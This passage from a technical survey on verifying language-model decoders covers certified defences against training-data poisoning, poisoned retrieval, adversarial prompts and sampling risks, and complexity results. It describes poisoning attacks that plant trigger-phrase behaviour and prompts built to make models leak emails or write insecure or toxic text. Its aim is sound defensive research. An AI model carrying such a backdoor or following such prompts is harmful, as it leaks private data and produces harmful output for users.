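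The paper's algorithm for validity, Targeted Partition Aggregation, counts how many votes an attacker must capture before a chosen token wins. The attack that captures the fewest votes repeatedly takes one from whichever token is leading and gives it to the target. If three tokens have 12, 5 and 3 votes and the target is the one with 3, five such moves leave the leader with 7 and the target with 8. The formula printed in the paper appears to return 8, the target's final vote count, instead of 5, the number of moves. This would overstate the radius whenever the target starts with any votes.

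For a target phrase, they compute a radius for each token, assuming that the attacker has already produced the tokens before it, and again take the smallest. The smallest radius is a sound bound, but a needlessly weak one. The attacker has to win the vote for every token to produce the phrase, so the largest radius is also a sound bound. If the radii for "mix bleach with ammonia" are 2, 3, 9 and 1, the smallest guarantees almost no protection, while the largest guarantees that an attacker who alters eight examples cannot produce the phrase.

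Both bounds cover only responses that begin with these exact words. An attacker might elicit the phrase later in the text, after a different prefix, or elicit the same advice in other words. Ruling that out would require listing every prefix that could come first and every harmful wording that could follow.

### How far the guarantees reach

For their stability tests, Ghitu and Wicker trained ensembles of 20 models on Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. The table shows results for OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The budget is the number of altered training examples. The last two rows show how many tokens at the start of a response cannot change, on average.

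| Budget | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token cannot change | 94.6% | 83.2% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| First token cannot become a chosen harmful one | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 82.6% | 54.8% |
| Stable tokens, basic voting | 6.14 | 2.82 | 1.44 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Stable tokens, with a run-off vote | 8.09 | 6.55 | 3.65 | 1.89 | 0.80 |

At a budget of 9, a token is safe under basic voting only if all 20 models agree, so the guarantee usually ends at the first or second word. Two larger models had similar horizons, which fell from about 6 tokens at a budget of 1 to less than half a token at a budget of 9.

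It is not entirely clear which decoder these horizons describe. In the main text, the models vote one token at a time, but according to an appendix, each model wrote its answer only once and the program stored it. In that case, a model's vote on the fifth token would depend on its own first four tokens, which may differ from the ones that won the vote. The first-token results are unaffected.

The strongest result concerns software agents that call external tools. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples, covering 150 tools, into 500 shards of 100 examples and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would need to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5 percent of the data, to replace the call with another valid one; the theoretical maximum is about 250. The ensemble of these models chose the correct tool 67 percent of the time, compared with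 40 percent for the model without fine-tuning, so a certified call can still be wrong.

Voting took about 150 seconds per response on one graphics processor, which ran the 500 models in turn, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all the models in parallel would remove most of the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models could share the rest, made voting about six times faster but lowered the median radius to 163 and the accuracy to 54 percent.

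Real attacks may be much weaker than the worst case. In a separate test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10 percent of the preference data, far more than their 20-model certificates cover, to make models mention a chosen subject after a trigger phrase. In the case where the attack worked best, voting still cut its success rate from 48.9 to 5.7 percent.

Part of the gap comes from assuming that one altered example gives an attacker control of a whole model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops this assumption for classifiers whose training labels an attacker may flip. It computes how many flips each model can withstand and obtains stronger guarantees from few shards. A similar analysis for language models would reduce the number of models that have to vote, but the exact method applies to sufficiently wide networks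 and covers only label changes.

### What keeps the list short

Both certificates depend on large margins, and language models often have them. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of plausible next tokens, or branching factor. This is the exponential of the average entropy per token, so an even choice between two tokens gives a factor of 2. Training a model to follow instructions and behave safely reduced the factor by two to five times overall, and in some cases lowered it from 12 to as little as 1.2 at the start of a response. It often fell further as the text grew longer. Like the near-tie counts by Chu and colleagues, these averages come from fixed prompts without an attacker, so they do not bound a candidate set.

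Short outputs help for the same reason. On RealtimeQA, Xiang and colleagues certified 71 percent of Mistral's answers when the model picked from a list of options, but only 37 percent when it wrote the answer itself with the decoding method. Some of that difference reflects accuracy, which was 81 percent with options and 62 percent without. Tool calling also benefits, since the models choose among 150 tools instead of writing at length.

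Voting on several tokens at once also shortens the path. Each of Ghitu and Wicker's models can write a phrase of, say, five tokens on its own before the ensemble votes on whole phrases. The ensemble's choice is fed back only between phrases, so the prefix problem arises only there. However, models that word their phrases slightly differently split the vote. In Ghitu and Wicker's tests, later phrases were often easier to certify than earlier ones because the models settled into standard refusals.

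RobustRAG also benefits from its fallback token, which limits an uncertain step to at most two known tokens. A decoder with a latent input z could similarly fall back to a token computed without z. In the toy decoder, the highest logit leads the next highest by at most 0.4 when A is on top and at most 0.8 when B is. With a threshold of 0.5 on this lead, the decoder would emit B for z below -0.7 and the fallback everywhere else. With a threshold of 0.9, it would always emit the fallback, leaving only one possible text regardless of z. A low threshold can lengthen the list. At 0.3, for example, A, B and the fallback are all possible. A fallback therefore helps only when the threshold is high enough to suppress most of the competing tokens, and the output then carries less information about the input.

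The property being certified matters as much as the decoder. RobustRAG can certify a biography with hundreds of possible wordings because it needs only the lowest score among them, whereas a stability certificate fails if even one word might change. Ghitu and Wicker found the same effect for the first token alone. At a budget of 5, they could rule out a chosen harmful first token for 99.1 percent of prompts, but could guarantee an unchanged first token for only 70.2 percent.

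Both methods could also follow more branches than they do. When RobustRAG's proof fails at η = 0, the attacker may be able to make only some tokens win. If the top token has a summed probability of 3.2 and one passage is corrupted, another token needs at least 2.2 from the nine clean passages to win. The probabilities from those nine passages add up to at most 9, so no more than four tokens can be candidates, and a verifier could follow each of them. In the vote of 12, 5 and 3, an attacker with five captured votes can make any of the three tokens win, but no others. With seven captured votes, any token in the vocabulary can win, so the list is too long to follow.

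*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) already searches such a tree in reinforcement learning, where a program learns which actions earn the most reward. It trains separate programs on separate shards and lets them vote on each action. One of its certificates proves that a particular action cannot change. Another follows every action that the poisoned votes could select and returns the lowest total reward. A tolerant property of text would need the second kind, which allows the actions to vary as long as the outcome stays good enough.

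### Newer certificates

Most later guarantees for retrieval-based systems apply to an earlier stage, before the model writes its final answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with RobustRAG, argues that voting on keywords or tokens loses information and works poorly for complex answers. Its method has the model answer from each document separately, uses a second model to detect contradictions between the answers, and keeps the largest set of documents with no detected contradictions among their answers. If at most a fifth of the documents are corrupt and the detector's error rates are low enough, the chance of keeping a corrupt document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

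*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that its filter removes every poisoned document if these are a minority and lie far enough from the clean ones in a separate model's internal representation. The proof does not analyze the model that writes the answer. It also does not determine the final text, because poisoned documents can still influence which clean ones the filter keeps.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, come closer to the setting of bound propagation. They combine the retrieved texts into one embedding and bound how far a limited number of poisoned texts can move it. This bound defines an input region from which a verifier for the decoder could in principle start. They do not take this step, so their proof limits the change in the embedding but not in the answer.

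*CertMoE* (October 2026) describes certified robustness as less developed for generated sequences than for classification. It suggests treating each generation step as a classification and certifying it with existing methods. By Ghitu and Wicker's argument, this works only up to the first token that might change, unless the verifier also follows the alternative tokens.

A different approach avoids listing what the model might write and instead checks a list of texts that it should not write. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, want a chatbot to stay on its subject whatever the prompt. They add a small guide model, trained only on suitable text, which never sees the prompt. The main model proposes a response y, and the program accepts it only if

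L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) G(y),

where L and G are the probabilities that the main model and the guide assign to y, x is the prompt, N is the length of y and k is now a chosen tolerance. After T rejected proposals the program declines to answer. Each attempt produces y with probability at most L(y | x), so the chance of emitting y is at most T · 2^(kN) G(y). The prompt does not appear in this bound, which therefore holds for every possible attack.

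The bound applies to one text at a time, and nobody can list every unsuitable text, so Emde and colleagues report the largest bound over a finite dataset of examples. As with RobustRAG's sampled responses, the worst case may be missing from the dataset. The total risk can also be much larger than the risk of any one text, since a billion unsuitable texts with a probability of one in a billion each would have a total probability of 1.

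## What changes when tokens are sampled?

A sampling decoder draws each token at random from the softmax probabilities. Exponentials are always positive, so every token has a positive probability at every step, whatever the input. The claim that a forbidden token never appears is therefore false for every z.

In the toy decoder from the earlier sections, A's logit is always 0.4 higher than D's, so greedy decoding never emits D. Under sampling, its probability at the first step is

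p(D) = 1 / (1 + exp(A - D) + exp(B - D) + exp(C - D)),

which rises from 0.15 at z = -1 to 0.30 at z = 1. (This is the softmax formula with top and bottom divided by exp(D).) A verifier has to ask how likely a violation is, and the property becomes

Pr[D(z) violates φ] ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where the probability covers the decoder's random choices, D(z) again stands for the whole text, and δ is a tolerance fixed in advance. If the violation is emitting token D first, the toy decoder satisfies the property for δ = 0.3 but not for δ = 0.2. The formula also turns bounds on logits into bounds on probabilities, since upper bounds on the differences give a lower bound on p(D) and lower bounds give an upper one.

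Unlike argmax, softmax probabilities vary continuously with z, so under sampling a small change in z changes the probability of any text only slightly, even where two tokens tie. But every input can now produce every text, because no token has probability zero. Following a branch narrows the range of z that the verifier has to consider under greedy decoding, but not under sampling.

### Top-k and top-p sampling

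Very unlikely tokens matter because there are so many of them. The idealised bell curve used earlier for Llama 3 has 128,000 tokens and a top logit 19 above the mean. A token with an average logit has a probability of at most 6 in a billion, but all the tokens on the curve have a combined probability of up to about 0.4 percent. Over 100 steps, the decoder has up to a 35 percent chance of drawing at least one of them.

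Many programs discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling adds tokens in order of decreasing probability until their total probability reaches p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

Top-k and top-p sampling give discarded tokens probability zero, so a claim that the decoder never produces a certain token can be true again, but the cut-off makes token probabilities jump as z changes. With k = 2, the toy decoder keeps A and B when z is below 0.2 and A and D when z is above it, so D's probability jumps from 0 to 0.40 at z = 0.2. With top-p sampling, probabilities jump wherever the running total crosses p. With p = 0.7, A and B together reach 0.73 at z = -1, so D is discarded. At z = 0 they reach only 0.64, so D stays, with a rescaled probability of 0.27.

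A verifier can treat these cut-offs much like argmax. Top-k sampling certainly keeps a token if at most k - 1 others can score higher anywhere in the region, and certainly removes it if at least k others score higher everywhere in the region. If neither condition holds, the verifier must allow for both outcomes, so the lower bound on that token's probability is 0.

### Fixing the random numbers

A sampling program becomes deterministic once its random numbers are fixed. The Gumbel-max trick, the exact sampling method behind Gumbel-softmax, makes this case easy to analyse. It draws a number u between 0 and 1 for every token at every step, computes γ = -log(-log u), and emits

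yₜ = argmax (ℓₜ(v) + γₜ(v)), taken over all v in V.

For a fixed draw, the noise only adds a constant to each logit. This shifts the bounds on the difference between two logits but doesn't widen them, so candidate sets, splitting and integer programs all work as they do for greedy decoding. Suppose the noise for A, B, C and D is 0.1, 0.3, 2.1 and -0.5. C's noisy logit is 2.1 + 0.2z, which is higher than the others throughout [-1, 1], so the decoder emits C for every z, although greedy decoding never would.

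Repeating such a proof for many independent draws of the noise would give a statistical guarantee for the whole region. If a verifier succeeded on all of 1,000 draws, we could be 95 percent confident that it would succeed on at least 99.7 percent of draws, and therefore that the chance of a violation is at most 0.3 percent for every z in the region. This estimate can be very pessimistic, because a draw counts as a failure if even one z violates the property, and different draws may fail at different points.

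How often does a draw give the same token across the region? *Parallel Sampling via Counting* (2024) applies one draw of Gumbel noise to a list of distributions and compares each token's smallest and largest probability in the list. The same comparison works for a region. If lo(v) and hi(v) are the smallest and largest probabilities of token v over Z, a draw selects one token for all of Z with probability at least

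Σ lo(v) / Σ hi(v), with both sums over all v in V.

For the toy decoder with z in [0.4, 0.6], this is 0.968 / 1.032, or about 94 percent. If each of 20 steps were this stable, at least 28 percent of draws would produce a single text for the whole region.

### The probability of one text

The probability of a particular text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Bounding this product over a region involves no joining, because the text fixes every embedding that the decoder feeds back and only z varies.

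However, small uncertainties in token probabilities compound over the length of the text. If each token's probability lies in [0.8, 0.9] at each of 20 steps, the text's probability lies between 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012 and 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. The upper bound is about ten times the lower bound after 20 steps, and about 130,000 times after 100.

Part of this width may come from ignoring that the token probabilities depend on the same z, a common problem with interval arithmetic. Suppose z ranges over [-1, 1] and two successive tokens have probabilities 0.85 + 0.05z and 0.85 - 0.05z. Each probability lies in [0.8, 0.9], so multiplying the intervals gives [0.64, 0.81]. Multiplying the formulas first gives 0.7225 - 0.0025z², which stays between 0.72 and 0.7225.

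### How far two inputs can diverge

Comparing two inputs does not require listing any texts. Let p and q be the next-token distributions for inputs z and z′ after the same prefix. Their total variation distance is

d = ½ Σ |p(v) - q(v)| = 1 - Σ min(p(v), q(v)),

which is also the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q can give to any set of tokens. Suppose d is at most 0.01 for every prefix that the two texts could share.

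The argument uses a coupling, a way of generating both texts together so that each has its correct distribution and they agree as often as possible. At each step:

1. With probability 1 - d, draw one token in proportion to min(p(v), q(v)) and give it to both texts.
2. Otherwise, draw the first text's token from what remains of p and the second text's token from what remains of q.

Each text on its own still follows the right probabilities, because the two cases add up to p for one text and q for the other. While the texts agree, they share a prefix, so the limit of 0.01 applies to the next step and they agree again with probability at least 0.99. They therefore agree for all 100 steps with probability at least 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and differ with probability at most about 0.63.

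Two independent runs would usually differ far more often than coupled runs, even from the same input. The coupling is used only in the proof, and the conclusion applies however the program draws its random numbers. A property can hold for one text and fail for the other only if the texts differ, so the probabilities of a violation at z and z′ differ by at most 0.63.

That is a weak guarantee. If a violation has probability 0.05 at z, the bound allows 0.68 at z′. To limit the change to 0.05 over 100 steps, d would have to be at most about 0.0005. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose that at every step both inputs give one common token a probability of 0.99, and each gives the remaining 0.01 to a token that has probability zero under the other. The only text that both can produce repeats the common token 100 times, so the distance between the two distributions of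 texts is 0.63, as large as the bound allows.

Running the program on both inputs with the same Gumbel noise is also a coupling, but *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) proves that it is not always the best one. *Speculative Coupled Decoding for Training-Free Lossless Acceleration of Autoregressive Visual Generation* (2025) proves that the two runs choose the same token with probability at least (1 - d) / (1 + d). If d = 0.01 at each of 100 steps, this guarantees only that the texts differ with probability at most 0.86. In experiments with real next-token distributions, however, *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) found that shared Gumbel noise often came close to the optimal agreement rate of 1 - d.

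Proving that d is small requires very tight logit bounds. If two tokens have probability 0.50 each, raising one logit by 0.02 and lowering the other by 0.02 changes the probabilities to 0.51 and 0.49, so d is 0.01. Relaxing a single softmax can loosen the bounds by far more than 0.02. Confident predictions are less sensitive, because small logit changes barely affect the probabilities when one token's logit is far above the rest.

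### A tree of prefixes for one prompt

For a fixed prompt, running the network gives the next-token probabilities directly, and the remaining difficulty is the number of texts. BEAVER, the system by Wadhwa and colleagues, explores the texts as a tree. Each node is a prefix x, and its weight μ(x) is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The program repeatedly picks the unfinished prefix with the largest weight, runs the network on it once, and adds a child for each possible next token v, with weight

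μ(xv) = μ(x) · p(v | x).

It then updates two bounds on the probability that the response satisfies the property:

lower = total weight of finished texts that satisfy it,

upper = 1 - total weight of texts that violate it.

If no continuation can undo a violation, the program can stop at the first prefix that violates the property and subtract that prefix's whole weight at once.

In this example, the vocabulary consists of a harmless token A, a forbidden token D and an end marker. At the first step, their probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. After one or more A's, they are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The property to verify is that D never appears.

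| Network runs | Satisfying text found | Violating prefix found | Lower bound | Upper bound | Unfinished prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | 1 | empty text, 1 |
| 1 | empty text, 0.3 | D, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | A, 0.6 |
| 2 | A, 0.42 | A D, 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.84 | A A, 0.12 |
| 3 | A A, 0.084 | A A D, 0.012 | 0.804 | 0.828 | A A A, 0.024 |

The true probability is 0.825. Both bounds are sound after every run because the gap between them is exactly the weight of the unfinished prefixes, all of which the lower bound counts as violating the property and the upper bound counts as satisfying it.

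Real vocabularies would create too many children, so BEAVER drops unlikely tokens and prefixes from the tree. It adds their probability to a running total included in the upper bound, so the bounds still apply to the full model.

The program stops when every unfinished prefix has a weight of at most ε. Prefixes of the same length have a total weight of at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of them can exceed ε. With ε = 0.001 and a limit of 32 tokens, the search therefore needs fewer than 32,000 network runs. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no method that expands one prefix per run can reach the same ε in fewer runs. But a small ε doesn't guarantee a small gap between the bounds, because many low-weight prefixes can have a large total weight. In their shell-command example with ε = 0.08, the search stops after eight runs with bounds of 0.58 and 0.91.

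### Results for BEAVER

The newest version of the paper tests five models on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combines a request with instructions meant to make the model violate a property by leaking an email address, writing insecure code or producing toxic text. A prompt counts as risky if the upper bound implies that at least 10 percent of responses violate the property.

| Model | Risky, privacy | Risky, code | Risky, toxicity |
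|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 | 103 | 54 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 | 117 | 281 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 | 120 | 262 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 | 97 | 93 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 | 155 | 279 |

The average prompt took 19 network runs for privacy, 538 for toxicity and 1,139 for code. Wadhwa and colleagues compare BEAVER's tree with a simpler verifier that samples complete responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. For Qwen3-30B on toxicity, the simpler verifier proved 4 prompts risky after about 740,000 runs in total, while BEAVER proved 93 risky after about 175,000. Sampling keeps drawing likely responses that have already been counted, which add nothing to the bounds.

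An earlier version covered twelve models and four tasks, with at most 100 runs per prompt. Results varied greatly between tasks. Qwen3-4B, for example, was certified risky on 63 percent of privacy prompts but none of the toxicity prompts. Llama-3.2-3B looked safest on privacy, at 9 percent, but its searches used nearly the whole budget, so that figure may reflect loose bounds.

Many prompts remain undecided even with more computation. For Qwen3-4B on code, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average number of runs from 219 to 6,126. The lower ε reduced the number of undecided prompts from 176 to 99 and the average gap from 0.39 to 0.15.

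The guarantees also depend on how the property is defined. Toxicity means a score of at least 0.5 from a particular classifier, and insecure code means a match with a list of patterns, so errors in the classifier or the list carry over to the guarantees. The responses were at most 16 or 32 tokens long. Rounding also matters. Wadhwa and colleagues found that the probabilities reported by the model server varied slightly from run to run. A small variation should move the bounds only slightly, because there is no argmax to magnify it, but a bound close to the 10 percent threshold can be above it in one run and below it in another.

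For models that reason before answering, the tree covers only the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task and bounded the answer's probabilities after each chain. The bound is deterministic for a given chain, but conclusions about the model's reasoning in general are statistical. On the code task, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking drafted acceptable code in 164 chains, and 80 of those led to a provably risky answer. In the cases they inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line, which then appeared in the answer.

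### Trees cut to the likely tokens

LLMCHECKER, the earlier system by Gross and colleagues, builds a similar tree and passes it to a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes the probability of reaching certain states. At each step, LLMCHECKER keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches α or it has k of them, and sends the rest to a single dead-end state. Users can then ask how a text develops, such as whether its sentiment score ever exceeds a limit.

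The results are exact for the truncated process, but that process can omit much of the model's probability. In one test, Mistral-7B continued "The player won because" for five tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. LLMCHECKER computed a probability of 0.0365 for text with a male bias. The tree had 255,085 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check. Keeping 80 percent of the probability at each of five steps guarantees only 0.8⁵ = 33 percent of the total, so even if the limit of 15 tokens never takes effect, the full model's probability could be anywhere from 0.037 to about 0.71. A readability test used α = 0.6 over ten tokens, which guarantees only 0.6 percent.

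The cut can change the answer much less than it does in this worst case. For two tokens from Gemma-2B with α = 0.9, reducing k from 32,000 to 9 changed the answer from 0.005 to 0.004 and shrank the tree from 9,637 states to 499. A result of zero still shows only that the retained texts contain no violation.

The 2026 successor, *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, repairs this by adding the discarded probability back:

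P(tree) ≤ P(model) ≤ P(tree) + P(discarded) + P(cut off by the length limit).

Here P(tree) is the probability that a text in the tree has the desired property. The main test used a small GPT-2 model that lists the manufacturing steps for a part. A version trained on 15 percent of the data made no mistakes on the test set under greedy decoding. Under sampling, however, the tree covered only 90.7 percent of the probability on average, so the guaranteed interval was 0.907 to 1. For a version trained on 70 percent of the data, the interval was 0.974 to 1.

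The interval was much wider for an 87-million-parameter model that writes chemical formulas from a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. For the 90 prompts with at least one valid molecule in the tree, complete formulas had an average probability of 0.248 and valid molecules 0.084, so about three quarters of the probability lay outside the complete formulas.

### Searching for rare violations

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses a tree search to find violations that sampling would almost never produce. The method collects 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to a prompt and computes the average difference between the model's internal vectors for the two groups. This difference gives a harmful direction, and the search favors likely prefixes whose vectors point that way. A poor direction makes the search less useful, but the lower bound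 on the probability of harm remains sound because each harmful text found adds only its true probability.

They compare this with Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard way to bound a probability from independent samples. If n samples contain no violation, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is

1 - 0.025^(1/n).

One prompt asked Llama-3.2-3B for software to hack a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and naming any of three tools counted as harmful. With a budget of 1,000 tokens at temperature 1, sampling found no harmful responses and gave an interval from 0 to 0.092 for their probability. In its better run, the tree search proved that the probability was at least 0.00000004. The upper limit from sampling is about two million times this lower bound, and the tree search provides no upper bound. Sampling would need about 3.7 million responses, none of them harmful, to lower its limit to one in a million.

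The tree's lower bound is deterministic, unlike the sampling interval, which has a stated chance of being wrong. The search uses probabilities computed after top-k filtering. If the filter rescales them, the bound applies to the filtered decoder, not to unrestricted sampling. The printed pseudocode for the search's second phase also never removes a harmful text after counting it, so code that follows it literally could count the same text twice in the bound.

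Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own implementation of this search on 50 prompts per task, with the same budget per prompt as BEAVER. On the code task, it proved 12 prompts risky for one model and 13 for another, while BEAVER proved 19 and 18. The search can't prove a prompt safe because it doesn't give an upper bound on harm.

Statistical methods can extend these results from one prompt to many. *Lumos* (2025) draws 50 prompts at random, computes BEAVER's bounds for each, and uses the averages to bound, with 95 percent confidence, the expected probability of leaking private data. Across ten specifications, the lower bound for a Llama model averaged 0.39 and the upper bound averaged 0.90.

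| Method | Result | Guarantee | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues | lower and upper bound | deterministic | one prompt |
| Gross and colleagues | exact value | deterministic, for the truncated model only | one prompt |
| *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* | lower and upper bound | deterministic | one input |
| Nazeri and colleagues, tree | lower bound on harm | deterministic | one prompt |
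| Nazeri and colleagues, samples | lower and upper bound | 95 percent confidence | one prompt |
| *Lumos* | bounds on an average | 95 percent confidence | a distribution of prompts |

A finite set of prompts can sometimes be checked in full instead of sampled. In the newest BEAVER tests, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 300 code prompts from a population of 4,096 and concluded, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 45.9 percent of the population was provably risky for Llama-3.3-70B. A full run took an average of 4.7 seconds per code prompt across the five models. At that speed, checking all 4,096 would take a little over five hours and give an exact count.

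### Combining a tree with an input region

A region of latent vectors contains infinitely many inputs, so checking them one by one is impossible. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, give a general definition of the problem. Their networks can be random themselves, for example because each run switches off a random selection of neurons. A probabilistic specification requires

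ψ(output distribution) ≤ 0 for every input distribution in a given set,

where ψ assigns a number to each output distribution. The property at the start of this section has this form. Each z is an input distribution concentrated on one point, and ψ is the probability of a violation minus δ.

Berrada and colleagues' verifier attaches a function, called a multiplier, to each layer and combines these functions into an upper bound on ψ. Any choice of functions gives a sound bound. When ψ is an expected score, the best functions map each intermediate value to the expected score given that value. For a text decoder, the best function would map each z and prefix to the probability of an eventual violation. They tested only classifiers that run once, without a decoding loop. On MNIST classifiers with random weights, the method raised the share of images proved robust from 60.2 to 74.6 percent.

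*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) comes closer to an autoregressive loop, because it verifies neural networks that choose actions at random while controlling a system. Its models are interval Markov decision processes, in which each transition probability is known only to lie within an interval. The paper combines methods for bounding neural networks with probabilistic model checking to obtain guarantees on how the controlled system behaves.

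A text decoder could use the same idea by storing an interval on each branch of BEAVER's tree. Return to the three-token example, and suppose that over the region the probabilities lie in these ranges:

| | A | D | End marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | [0.55, 0.65] | [0.08, 0.12] | [0.27, 0.33] |
| After A | [0.17, 0.23] | [0.08, 0.12] | [0.65, 0.75] |

After two steps, the lower bound on the probability of avoiding D is 0.27 + 0.55 × 0.65 = 0.63, and the upper bound is 1 - 0.08 - 0.55 × 0.08 = 0.88. Requiring the probabilities at each step to sum to 1 narrows the bounds to 0.67 and 0.87. For example, A and the end marker can't both be at their minimum at the first step, because D would then need a probability of 0.18, which is above its upper bound. With a single fixed input, the bounds after two steps were 0.72 and 0.84.

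No published work seems to have built such a tree for a text decoder. Each time BEAVER runs the network, this method would have to propagate bounds over the region instead, and nobody has yet obtained useful bounds of this kind for a complete language model. Splitting the region would tighten the intervals, but each piece would need its own tree, because sampling can produce every text from every piece.

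Alternatively, a verifier could use the coupling argument and build only one tree. It would run BEAVER at the centre of the region, then add the largest possible change in the probability of a violation between the centre and any other point. If d between these points is at most 0.0005, this adds at most 0.016 over 32 tokens. But the limit on d must hold after every prefix, including the many that the tree never reaches.

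Interval trees look more practical for a small decoder whose latent vectors lie on a line segment. Cutting the segment into 100 pieces and bounding 1,139 prefixes for each piece (BEAVER's average on the code task) would take 113,900 rounds of bound propagation, or about three hours at a tenth of a second per round.

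## Is the problem harder in principle than verifying other networks?

Verifying a greedy decoder with ReLU layers and a maximum length is no harder in principle than verifying an ordinary ReLU network, since both problems are NP-complete. Without the length limit, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case correctly. Sampling adds a different difficulty, because computing an exact probability requires counting texts instead of finding one. These are worst-case results, so a particular decoder may be much easier to verify.

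### A fixed maximum length

A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check, where the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the question is whether some z in Z makes the decoder violate the property φ. The obvious certificate is z itself, since a program can run the decoder on z for T steps and test φ on the resulting text.

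Katz and colleagues used this argument for ordinary ReLU networks in 2017, in the paper that introduced Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found a gap in the argument, which does not limit how many digits the real numbers in the input need. If every counterexample had infinitely many digits, a program could not finish reading one.

Their repair uses a different certificate, which records whether each ReLU's input is negative. With these choices fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a suitable input, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. By a standard theorem, a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution also has one whose number of digits is polynomial in the size of the program. So if a counterexample exists, a short one does too, and the original argument works.

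The same certificate works for text if it also lists the token emitted at each step. Unrolling T steps gives one network about T times the size of a single step, or somewhat more if each step rereads the whole prefix. Argmax selects token v at a step if v satisfies V - 1 linear inequalities, one for each other token, and v's embedding is a constant. The function can jump where the selected token changes, but it is still piecewise linear because Sälzer and Lange's definition doesn't require neighbouring pieces to meet. In practice, the integer program for digit captions searches for such a certificate.

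The number of possible texts does not make the problem harder either, because a problem in NP can have exponentially many candidates as long as each is short. Suppose each step has 1,000 ReLUs, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and T is 100. There are about 2¹⁵⁶¹ possible texts, but each takes only about 1,561 bits to write down. The ReLU pattern takes 100,000 bits, so adding the text makes the certificate less than 2 percent longer.

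To show that the problem is also NP-hard, one translates a known hard problem into it. In 3SAT, one has a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let the latent vector contain one number between 0 and 1 for each of m variables. At step i, the decoder gives token "1" the logit zᵢ and token "0" the logit 0.5, with all other tokens lower, so it emits one bit. After m steps it computes, for each clause,

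1 - ReLU(1 - a - b - c),

replacing a by 1 - a where the clause contains "not a". The result is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. With n clauses and a total of s, the decoder gives a forbidden token the logit s - n + 0.5 and a harmless one the logit 0. The forbidden token wins only if s = n, so the decoder can emit it exactly when the formula has a solution.

This clause formula comes from the proofs for ordinary networks. Those proofs also need extra neurons to make each real-valued input behave like a 0 or a 1, and Sälzer and Lange had to repair that part too. In a text decoder, the argmax does this rounding instead.

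Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, and also with only three different values for the weights and biases. Even within the same complexity class, known exact methods can take exponentially longer on the larger, unrolled network.

### Exponentials and finite precision

The softmax in attention uses exponentials, so fixing the ReLU pattern no longer leaves a linear program. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that, for certain smooth activation functions, exact verification is decidable only if some algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that involves the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked whether such an algorithm exists, and the question is still open.

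If a small error is acceptable, computing a network's output range is again NP-complete, but a small error before an argmax is not always acceptable in a text decoder.

Fixed-precision arithmetic avoids this difficulty. Each coordinate of z has a fixed number of bits, and a proposed violation can be checked by running the decoder itself, including its exponentials and rounding. Finding a violation is therefore also in NP for a transformer decoder with a maximum length. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) proved NP-completeness for ordinary networks with fixed precision.

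An earlier paper, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), seemed to show that rounding makes verification harder. It proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard and attributed the added difficulty to the networks themselves. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes NP and is probably larger.

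Alsmann and colleagues instead attribute the increase to the language for stating properties, which can refer to individual bits. But they also show that the problem stays NP-complete with this language if the network already stores its weights in the format it runs in. The PSPACE-hardness result applies when the network is converted to a separately specified format, where a few digits can specify a very large number of bits.

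### No length limit

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* that an idealised transformer can simulate any Turing machine. A Turing machine is a standard model of a computer, with a finite set of states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

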